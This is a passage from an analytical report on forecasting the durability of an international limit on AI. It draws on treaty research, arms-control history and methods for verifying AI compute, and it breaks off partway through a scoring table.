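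### Structure shapes the treaty as well

A regime's outcome also depends on its treaty, and the treaty depends partly on the problem. Mitchell describes this as *endogeneity*, meaning that one supposed cause of an outcome is partly the result of another.

The ozone treaty had far fewer actors to police than the wildlife treaty, which affected behaviour directly. Mitchell points out that this difference also influenced the treaties' enforcement provisions and the monitoring roles governments gave to campaign groups and companies. Those provisions may also have affected behaviour. If the ozone treaty does better, it is therefore hard to tell how much is due to its provisions and how much to the kind of problem that made those provisions attainable.

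The usual remedy is to compare treaties on problems with the same structure. This works only if structure leaves negotiators some choice of design, because otherwise treaties on similar problems would all be alike and there would be no differences in design to study. Mitchell considers it unrealistic that negotiators would make no real choices. He thinks it more reasonable to expect that states with similar problems choose among real but constrained alternatives.

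The structure of a problem also seems to affect how states design agreements outside the environment. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, introduced a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and coded each for the problems it had to solve, such as enforcement and distribution. Koremenos (2011) argues that states deliberately include procedures for settling disputes in response to some of these problems, and may leave them out when the situation doesn't call for them.

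To see what this means for forecasting, suppose states have made 200 agreements, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. They agreed on inspections in 80 of the easy cases but only 20 of the hard ones. For both kinds of problem, inspections raise the share of agreements that states keep by 20 percentage points.

| Problem | Kept, with inspections | Kept, without inspections | Kept, all agreements |
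|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 86 of 100 (86%) |
| Hard | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Both | 84 of 100 (84%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

In the bottom row, inspections appear to add 38 points, nearly twice their real effect, because most of the inspected agreements dealt with easy problems. A forecaster who used the rate for all inspected treaties to predict the outcome of a hard-problem treaty with inspections would say 84%, when the right figure is 60%.

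Matching on structure alone gives a forecast of 44% for a hard problem. This is the right forecast if nobody yet knows what the treaty will contain, because it already allows for the one-in-five chance of inspections. Endogeneity therefore matters less to a forecaster than to a scholar who wants to isolate what the treaty achieved. The forecaster wants the whole effect of structure, including the part that works through the treaty's design.

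A treaty's design is a risky basis for predicting how an AI agreement would fare if the treaty addressed a different kind of problem. For example, predicting that an AI limit would hold because its negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol assumes that they could obtain similar clauses for AI. Matching treaties by problem structure reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The five features omit other things that shaped the older treaties, such as the number of actors, so a matched treaty's outcome may partly reflect clauses that an AI treaty would never get.

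Scholars also disagree about who joins treaties. States may sign mainly those they already intend to keep. If so, good compliance shows that the treaty screened out unwilling states, not that it restrained those that joined. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins accepted that this selection bias is a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. The dispute matters little for the ten-year outcome, because a limit counts as kept in either case.

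How much a treaty demands matters more. Mitchell and colleagues describe a well-known claim by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states fulfil "shallow" obligations, which require little adjustment, but may accept "deep" ones and then renege if they prove too burdensome. If that is right, a forecaster who relied on the good compliance records of shallow treaties would be too hopeful about an AI limit that required its parties to give something up.

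Young doubts that problem structure deserves so much attention. He holds that a regime's design often matters more than whether its problem is benign or malign. He contrasts the poor results of efforts to conserve Atlantic tuna, among generally friendly states, with the successful regime for Antarctica, which leading states launched at the height of the Cold War. The comparison shows that good relations between states are a poor guide to the outcome, but it is less convincing as evidence against the importance of structure. Overfishing is close to a pure collaboration problem, as Mitchell says, and friendly governments can still each want a larger catch.

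### Evidence from trade, arms control and American treaty practice

Much of the later statistical work on treaties measures their effects rather than whether states complied with them. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, is the broadest synthesis and reviews 224 studies across six policy areas. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help, and provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency did not.

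Policy area is a crude substitute for problem structure, but the result fits the older expectation that economic subjects are easier than security ones. Converting the result directly into weights would be risky. States can comply with a treaty that has no measurable effect, perhaps because it required little, and Poirier and Hoffman say that some treaties have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit. The result also doesn't settle whether AI counts as an economic subject or a security one.

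Mitchell and colleagues report that findings also differ by method. Most statistical studies of the protocols on European air pollution found little effect on emissions, whereas case studies of environmental regimes often find at least a moderate influence. One likely reason is that statistical studies average the effect over all members, while case studies look for influence on particular states. For an AI limit that depends mainly on the United States and China, a past regime's effect on the states that mattered most would be more informative than its average effect over many members.

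Arms control provides fewer cases, but they are closer to the present question. In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) examined 22 legally binding agreements that rivals have made since the end of the First World War. Using qualitative comparative analysis, he found that agreements tended to fail when great-power rivals accepted numerical limits on their national forces, or when they did not delegate any part of carrying out the agreement to an international body. He had also expected two routes to success, both involving delegation, but the analysis did not support either.

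Lippert's outcome measure is much closer to durability than those in the environmental databases. It covers how many years an agreement remained effective, whether parties suspended it or withdrew, and whether conflict eventually broke out. A cap on AI computing power would resemble the failing combination of rivals and limits on national forces. But the 22 agreements are not independent, since negotiators modelled some of them on earlier ones. Rivals may also turn to limits on national forces when relations are already dangerous, which would make the limits look less effective than they are.

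Lippert's account of why these agreements fail may be more useful than the count. The agreements fix a balance of power at one moment and adapt badly when it changes. States can move resources into weapons the agreement does not cover, and a party that sees itself falling behind may leave even if everyone has obeyed the agreement. If limits between rivals usually end this way, scores from the time of signing will miss much of what determines the outcome.

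Durability also depends on domestic politics. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that American agreements concluded as treaties, which need the Senate's consent, lasted longer than those concluded as executive agreements, which do not. He attributes the difference to the political difficulty of obtaining that consent. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that duration does not show how seriously a state committed itself. That objection matters less for forecasting whether a limit will last. But governments may choose the treaty form for agreements they already expect to last, so Nyarko's result does not prove that a Senate vote would make an AI limit more durable.

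### How unequal the weights can be

A forecaster can use the correlations to judge roughly how far to depart from equal weights. Suppose the forecaster has ten regimes, five with problems like AI's and five without, and wants to estimate the success rate for problems like AI's. Using only the five similar regimes would avoid bias, but one unusual case would move the estimate by 20 percentage points. Including the other five would reduce the effect of any one case, but would bias the estimate towards the success rate for dissimilar problems.

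The expected squared error is smallest when each similar regime gets 1 + *g*² ÷ *v* times the weight of each dissimilar one, where *g* is the true gap between the two groups' success rates and *v* is the variance of an average of five cases. If half of all regimes succeed, the Oslo-Seattle correlation of −0.11 corresponds to a gap of 0.11 and a variance of about 0.049, so the ratio is about 1.2 to 1. The database's correlation of −0.27 corresponds to a gap of 0.27 and a variance of about 0.046, so the ratio is about 2.6 to 1. A ratio of 10 to 1 would require a gap of about 0.56, and none of the correlations for malignity or uncertainty is close to that large.

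These ratios are based on malignity, and nobody has run the same test on the five features. Some of the five may predict outcomes better, and Lippert's results suggest that rivalry over relative power could be one of them, at least for arms agreements. Hindsight in the coding and the absence of declines in compliance are reasons to keep the weights closer to equal.

It is reasonable to give each regime in the more similar half about twice the weight of each regime in the less similar half, and to treat three to one as the most this evidence can support. The parameter that controls the weights should keep the ratio within that limit unless the forecaster has other grounds for exceeding it. With ten regimes, a two-to-one ratio gives each of the five similar regimes about 13% of the weight and each of the others about 7%. If the five similar regimes had all failed and the others had all held,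 this weighting would lower the forecast chance that AI governance holds from 50% to 33%. That change is large enough to matter, though the less similar regimes still carry a third of the total weight.

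## Scoring dual use and verifiability

Dual use and verifiability both affect how much one state can learn about what another is doing, so it makes sense to score them together. As before, a score of 1 means agreement is hardest. Each score comes from a test that another person could apply and might answer differently.

### Dual use

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Even artillery is used for avalanche control. A yes-or-no score for dual use would therefore distinguish arms treaties from treaties on refrigerants, but not from each other, because tanks, uranium enrichment and AI would all score 1.

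Vaynman and Volpe replace the single question with two. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. Battleships score high on both because their guns and armour set them apart from freighters, and both navies and the civilian economy use ships widely.

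If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, other states need closer access to detect a breach. That access reveals more information unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widespread. An inspector looking for armed drones in a commercial factory might also learn trade secrets, or how many military drones the country could build in wartime.

States can usually cope with one of these difficulties. They can accept intrusive inspections of an isolated technology, and they can do without inspections if the forbidden items are recognisable from a distance. The hardest case, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", is a technology that is widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are indistinguishable. States then need close monitoring but consider it too risky to allow.

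To test this, they tried to list every technology that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. They found 24 and split some into periods where the technology had changed, which gave 29 episodes. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Then they rated each episode high or low on both dimensions and used case studies to see what had troubled the negotiators.

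The most persuasive episodes involve technologies that moved from one category to another. Early satellites had distinct designs and few uses. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept strategic weapons out of orbit without inspections, because American officials thought their own intelligence services could recognise such weapons. During the 1970s satellites took on many more jobs, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations do not fully explain these failures, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, an agreement on long-range missiles, in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalling.

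Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the two shared boosters and launch sites, and an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed over inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets looked different, so the United States stopped asking for inspections.

A count of the outcomes in Vaynman and Volpe's data gives a rougher picture:

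| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 |

Distinguishability accounts for nearly all of the pattern. States reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the other 11. Three of the 18 agreements were terms that victors imposed on defeated powers.

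Integration appears to matter within those 11, but the difference depends on one classification. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical and modern biological technology as hard to distinguish, narrow in military use, and ubiquitous in civilian use, yet they place biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. This placement makes the theory fit the evidence better, because the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has none. If chemical technology were also in the dead zone, the counts would barely differ, at 2 of 5 and 2 of 6.

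These outcomes also concern whether states reached an agreement and how they monitored it, not whether they kept it for ten years. The link to durability is a reasonable inference, because if a civilian programme can hide a military one at the start of an agreement, it can also do so years later.

The scale for dual use counts how many of the two difficulties are present.

| Score | Observable test | Illustration |
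|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology has no significant military use, or foreign analysts can recognise the military version from a distance and only a few industries and military units use the technology | Refrigerants; long-range missiles in silos |
| 0.5 | Either the uses look alike or the technology is in wide use, but not both | Nuclear fuel production; warships |
| 1 | The uses look alike and the technology is in wide use | Biotechnology |

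A technology scores 1 if it is widely used in either the economy or the armed forces. This follows how Vaynman and Volpe treat most of their mixed cases. Chemical technology and biotechnology therefore both score 1. Inspectors now visit chemical plants, but this does not lower the score, because the inspections are part of the treaty's design and the score measures the problem as it was before the treaty.

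A weakness of the middle step is that it combines technologies with very different records. States reached agreements in all 16 of the distinguishable but integrated episodes and in only half of the indistinguishable but isolated ones. Scoring distinguishability alone would fit the record better, but it would ignore how much of the economy a limit might affect and would largely repeat the verifiability score.

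Frontier AI scores 1. The same chips in the same building can train a model for a bank or for an air force, and Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the software. They also expect AI to become part of many other military and civilian systems. They therefore forecast that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable obstacles, and they suggest that states limit observable behaviour instead of capabilities. Under such limits, however, governments could respond only after the damage was done.

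That forecast is less well supported than the score. Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data any technology that merely enables or improves weapons, such as electricity. AI is arguably one of these, so their forecast extends the theory beyond the cases that support it. The forecast also concerns military uses, whereas a cap on all very large training runs would not require separating military from civilian runs.

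*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a similar workaround for the years between the world wars. A ban on all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have badly harmed the civilian economy. A general cap on AI training would likewise be easier to check but would restrict civilian uses. Both difficulties come from dual use, so the cap does not lower the score.

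Open-weight AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, also scores 1. A user can repurpose such a model without building anything an outsider might notice.

### Verifiability

Verifiability is how reliably one party can tell whether another is keeping an agreement, while revealing no more secret information than both accept. Coe and Vaynman explain why the definition includes secrecy. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. But the inspectors may also learn military secrets. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles, for example, may also show how to attack the base.

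In the model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the floor), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the ceiling). If satellites and spies reach the floor by themselves, a "closed deal" without inspections is possible. If they don't, but the floor is below the ceiling, an "open deal" with inspections is possible. If the floor is above the ceiling, no deal will work.

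Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the reward if the other side catches it or if its success reveals the cheating.

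With invented values of *p* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 2 + 8*d*, so the chance of detection must be at least 37.5%. If the weapon is more decisive and *G* is 45, the right side rises to 8 and the minimum chance of detection to 75%. Suppose that in both cases the inspected state refuses any monitoring that would raise detection above 60%, because such monitoring would reveal too much. The two states can then agree to limit the first weapon but not the second, even with the same inspectors and equipment.

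With AI, governments may disagree most about *G*. A government that expects a secret lead to be decisive needs much closer monitoring of the same data centres than one that expects its rivals to catch up within months.

The model also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect detection, a state facing a cheating rival would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. In theory, then, monitoring methods that reveal only breaches could help an agreement more than weakening the motive to cheat would.

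Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases, which account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Conscripts and commercial factories could switch to military use quickly, so limits would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspections would expose how far their stocks of war material had dwindled.

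The inspections that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed after the 1991 Gulf War were mostly of his palaces and the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors with enough access to confirm this would also have learned things that could help the American campaign to overthrow Saddam. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

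The last set, from the Cold War, shows that a severe trade-off can become mild. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later settled on narrower access. The United States devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

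Coe and Vaynman chose these cases and relied on records of what officials believed, so the evidence shows that the trade-off is real but not how often it decides the outcome. The evidence also covers only how agreements are made. The inequality gives a reason to expect an effect on how long they last, since poor detection leaves cheating attractive for as long as the limit is in force.

Their three outcomes suggest a scale:

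| Score | Observable test | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without the host's help, other states can find the sites or objects that matter and judge whether the host is keeping the limit | Battleships |
| 0.5 | Other states can find most of the sites unaided but need access to judge compliance, and some plausible form of access would show a serious breach without exposing the host's main secrets | Nuclear facilities |
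| 1 | Other states cannot reliably find the sites, or any access good enough to show a breach would expose secrets the host will not give up | Biological weapons laboratories |

Commercial secrets, like military ones, can hinder verification. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information.

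### What outsiders can find out about AI

AI's verifiability depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on very large training runs is the easiest to verify, because such runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI would score 1, since little outside a command post would show whether officers were following it.

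Large data centres are fairly easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The main sign is cooling equipment unusually large for the building. One image classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, so satellites have nothing distinctive to detect.

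Power use is a weaker clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which would be conspicuous on most grids. But some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce power in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined government could perhaps power a hidden site off the grid.

Records of chip sales help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think others could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need.

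Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Finding a data centre does not show what it is computing. Nuclear facilities posed a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who said in 1967 that states could often locate these facilities on their own but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection.

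Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed optimistic assessment. They conclude that states could eventually check the rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
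- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The last three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three could reveal much more about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a cheating state could get around the technical methods until research and engineering make substantial progress.

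Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to check the data entering and leaving a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways of confirming where a chip is. Its ratings illustrate Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since on-site inspection is established but invasive, while estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers is non-invasive but new. The paper also suggests that export controls could be used to test methods that a wider agreement would need.

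Sceptics doubt that better tools will solve the verification problem. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts that data centres and their power sources are visible, but argues that improving one part of a verification system can weaken another. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, while restricting access leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis would not break this cycle, because it would find more secrets as well as more violations in the same records.

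Daley's historical example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checks. Governments negotiating over AI might likewise limit only what they can see from outside.

Optimists and sceptics largely agree on what outsiders can see today, but differ over whether engineers can separate evidence of a breach from the other information that comes with it. The INF sensor shows that this is sometimes possible, but it only had to identify a type of missile. An AI monitor would have to check complicated work on a technology that keeps changing, despite the monitored state's strong incentive to deceive it.

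Neither side has a way to monitor research at undiscovered sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes reviewing training runs for forbidden methods, but acknowledges that this works only on monitored chips and cannot prevent algorithmic progress in secret data centres. Such progress would make the cap on computing power harder to verify, because better algorithms need less computing power for the same result. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours a cap but concedes that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and suggests that experts revise it regularly. A lower threshold would cover the new methods but also bring in smaller sites, which are harder to find.

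More efficient chips also make a computing cap harder for outside observers to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for ten years, the same electricity would support about 110 times as much computing. A 10-megawatt site, which holds 10,000 H100s in Koopmanschap and Barten's example, could then do the work of about 1.1 million H100s. Outsiders might be able to check a cap reliably when it takes effect but not by the time the ten-year outcome is due.

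Frontier AI tentatively scores 0.5 on verifiability. It passes the first part of the test because other states can find most of the largest data centres unaided. The second part depends on equipment that is mostly unbuilt or unproven, so AI is in roughly the same position as intermediate-range missiles before anyone devised the sensor. A forecaster who requires working equipment should score it 1, and the difference is large enough to justify calculating the forecast with both scores.

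The forecast assumes a limit has already taken effect, so the parties must have found some monitoring they could accept. This doesn't justify the lower score, because the same is true of every older regime, and counting it would again let the treaty's design influence a score for the problem.

Open-weight AI scores 1. Training a large open-weight model leaves the same traces as training any other, and outsiders would see at once if a developer published one in breach of a ban. Use after release is harder to verify, because anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working over several months and do not claim that these methods would catch small-scale use. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis. An agreement that depended on what people did with downloaded models would therefore require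 inspections of ordinary offices and homes, which states would find hard to carry out and harder to accept.

### Where the two scores overlap

Vaynman and Volpe argue that dual use hinders agreements because it makes breaches harder to detect and inspections more revealing. Verifiability measures the same two problems. Coe and Vaynman treat resemblance to civilian technology as one reason monitoring fails. The two theories are closely related, and Jane Vaynman is an author of both.

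Some of the evidence also overlaps. Both studies discuss why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and limits on missiles succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the growing difference between missiles and space rockets, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on this difference. Both explanations could be partly right, but a forecaster who treats the episode as separate support for each feature is counting it twice.

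The scoring can also count one fact twice. Open-weight AI scores 1 on both features and missiles in silos score 0 on both, so these two features alone put them 2 apart. Much of that gap may reflect the single fact that satellites can recognise a missile silo but not a dangerous use of a downloaded model. The greatest possible distance over five features is 5, so that fact could account for two-fifths of the range.

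Whether a technology is dual-use does not always predict how easily a limit on it can be verified. Intermediate-range missiles were clearly military, but their launchers could move at night, and satellites could not keep count. Ships have many civilian uses, yet the great powers could monitor each other's battleships. Scoring dual use also accounts for the civilian benefits a state would give up under a limit, which verifiability does not capture.

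It is therefore better to keep both features and check how much their overlap matters. To check, a forecaster can recalculate the distances using the average of the two scores as a single feature. Frontier AI scores 0.75 on this combined feature, and open-weight AI scores 1. If a precedent's weight changes sharply between the two calculations, much of its apparent similarity or dissimilarity to AI is due to double counting.

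## Scoring the role of firms, the pace of change and the distribution of gains

Dual use and verifiability concern what one state can find out about another. The remaining features concern the companies a limit would bind, how quickly the technology would make that limit outdated, and what each country would gain or lose.

### Private firms

A government can order its own forces to scrap a missile, but to limit AI it has to make companies comply, because they do most of the development. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

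Whether private ownership makes a limit harder to keep depends on who would pay for the limit and whether the leading firms would do better if everyone followed the same rules. Writing about pollution rules, Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell argued in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994) that regulation is most stable when the companies it binds also profit from it. If the companies bear the cost and the benefit is spread thinly across the public, the companies have a lasting reason to fight the rule, and few people have an equally strong reason to defend it.

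Firms that call for a "level playing field" may still prefer to have no rule. Suppose three developers each earn 10 a year and safety tests cost 1. A developer that tests alone also loses 4 in sales to faster rivals, so it earns 5. If a rule makes all three test, each earns 9. A firm therefore prefers a common rule to testing alone, but it would rather have no rule and earn 10.

Two things can change that. First, the tests may prevent accidents that would cost each firm more than 1 a year on average, in which case all three gain from the rule. Second, a government may already require tests at home, in which case the firms it regulates earn 5 and want their foreign rivals to bear the same cost. American banks were in roughly that position in the 1980s, before the leading economies agreed on common capital rules.

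The second situation may be developing in AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes a de facto licensing regime in which American officials use export controls to decide which models developers may release to the public and which only to approved users. American developers thus have a reason to want similar rules for Chinese developers. China is moving to require that its most capable models stay closed.

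The number of firms matters too. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that AI's supply chain has several chokepoints and that its production may tend toward concentration. Concentration would make supervision easier, but it would also give a few firms the means to resist if they agreed with one another. Robert Falkner argued in *Business Power and Conflict in International Environmental Politics* (2008) that firms often disagree, and that their divisions give governments room to act. A cap on computing power would divide the AI industry in this way, because chipmakers would lose sales while developers would save on some of their largest expenses.

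Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the heads of leading laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower AI development in September 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later that month. It provides for internal safety controls and external audits but places no legal duty on its signatories. Mahmood suspects that the accord may give laboratories cover for cutting unprofitable spending, and cites a leaked filing that showed a 2025 operating loss of $8 billion at Anthropic. A firm with that motive has every reason to keep to a limit while doing so saves money, but may abandon it once the spending becomes profitable.

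| Score | Observable test | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State bodies own and run most of what the limit would cover | Missiles |
| 0.5 | Private firms own most of it, a few of them dominate, and some of those few have backed a common rule or would clearly gain from one | Refrigerants |
| 1 | Private owners hold most of it, and either the leading ones would lose from a common rule or there are too many to supervise | Wildlife trade |

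Frontier AI scores 0.5. A sceptic could defend a 1 by arguing that calling for a slowdown requires no sacrifice until someone enforces it. Open-weight AI scores 1. A government can tell the few firms that train large models not to publish them, as China seems to be doing, but a limit on models already released would have to apply to everyone who has a copy.

Of the three features in this section, the role of firms has the weakest evidence as a predictor. Theory gives reasons to expect that dominant firms can both help and harm, and the supporting cases come mostly from environmental politics. The regime databases include no test of this feature. It is the first one to drop if a forecaster wants fewer features.

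### The pace of change

Negotiators who want to ban dangerous AI have to define it by something inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. If engineers later reach the same ability with less computing, the rule remains in force but no longer covers what the negotiators were worried about.

How long a threshold lasts depends on its safety margin. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes *m* times as much computing as the cap allows, and the amount it takes falls by a factor of *f* each year. The ability becomes possible under the cap after

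ln *m* ÷ ln *f* years.

With a tenfold margin, the cap works for 5.7 years if *f* is 1.5 but only 2.1 years if *f* is 3. To make it last ten years, negotiators would need a margin of *f*¹⁰, which is about 58 if *f* is 1.5 and 59,000 if *f* is 3. A cap set 59,000 times below the danger level would forbid much harmless work, and few governments would sign it.

Better methods can sharply reduce the computing that an ability requires. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model with a limited number of chips, yet R1 outperformed several top American models with a fraction of the computing, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*. A cap set just below what those American models used would not have covered R1. One model is not enough to estimate *f*. AI is also becoming much cheaper, as Klyman and Piliero note, which undermines any rule that relies on dangerous uses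 being expensive.

The United States has already had to change one technical threshold for AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists the successive American rules on chip exports to China, and an early update changed the performance levels at which the controls apply. The United States could make that change alone, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on it, and such talks can be slow. The global agreement on telecommunications took ten years to conclude, which is as long as the whole period the forecast covers. *Global Telecommunications Rules*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the ten years largely to the difficulty that countries with very different regulations had in accepting common ones.

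Governments also face a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that governments that regulate early may target the wrong risks, while those that wait may find the technology in the hands of people less willing to accept control.

The law of war offers the longest record of limits on changing technology, and the ban on balloon bombing is its best example. In 1899 the powers at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons. They limited the ban to five years because delegates expected a more accurate airship soon. When states renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) notes that the 1907 declaration is technically still in force, though it did not significantly restrict bombing in later wars.

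Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, observes that states were fairly willing to give up bombing by balloon but much less willing once they had aeroplanes. She also suggests that more states might have ratified the 1907 ban if it had not extended to "other new methods of a similar nature". Only that phrase could have made the ban cover later technology. Negotiators on AI would face the same choice between a narrow rule that goes out of date and a broad one that requires governments to give up things nobody has invented yet.

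The 1995 ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness has done much better. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that two decades later no party had broken it and no state had used such a weapon in war. The ban defines the weapon by its purpose, so it applies to a laser of any power or design. But Crootof also attributes its success to the fact that states understood exactly what they were giving up and could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily or to aim.

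Crootof and Watts each compared bans on weapons from the crossbow to the cluster bomb to see what the successful ones had in common. They agree that states rarely give up a weapon that works well. Crootof adds that most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to achieve some military goal. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

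Rapid change can therefore end a limit, even if its wording still fits, by making what it forbids much more valuable. Novelty alone is a poor guide to whether states will accept a limit. Watts found that they accepted early limits on aerial bombing and on chemical and biological weapons but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons. Governments tend to keep a technology when they don't know what it is worth. In a later paper, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts judged a specific treaty on such weapons unlikely in the near future, mainly because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be.

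This legal evidence deserves moderate weight. Both scholars knew how each ban had turned out when they looked for common traits, and they drew on many of the same cases. Crootof also says her list does not indicate how much each trait matters. When she combines the two lists, she gets twelve traits, almost as many as there are well-known bans to test them on.

Klyman and Piliero favour getting around the problem by limiting behaviour instead of technology, as Vaynman and Volpe also suggested. Their example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricts manoeuvres such as sailing dangerously close, whatever kind of ships the navies have. The approach is sensible, but the agreement also required little of either navy, which may explain its survival equally well. A rule against using AI for certain purposes would also become outdated slowly,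 but other states would find it harder to check compliance than to count chips.

The scale measures how a technical rule would have fared in the years before the agreement, which forecasters can establish without knowing the treaty's terms.

| Score | Observable test | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technical rule written ten years earlier would still have covered nearly everything it was meant to cover | Fur seal hunting |
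| 0.5 | The rule would have needed new figures or entries once or twice in the decade, of a kind that experts could foresee | Toxic chemicals |
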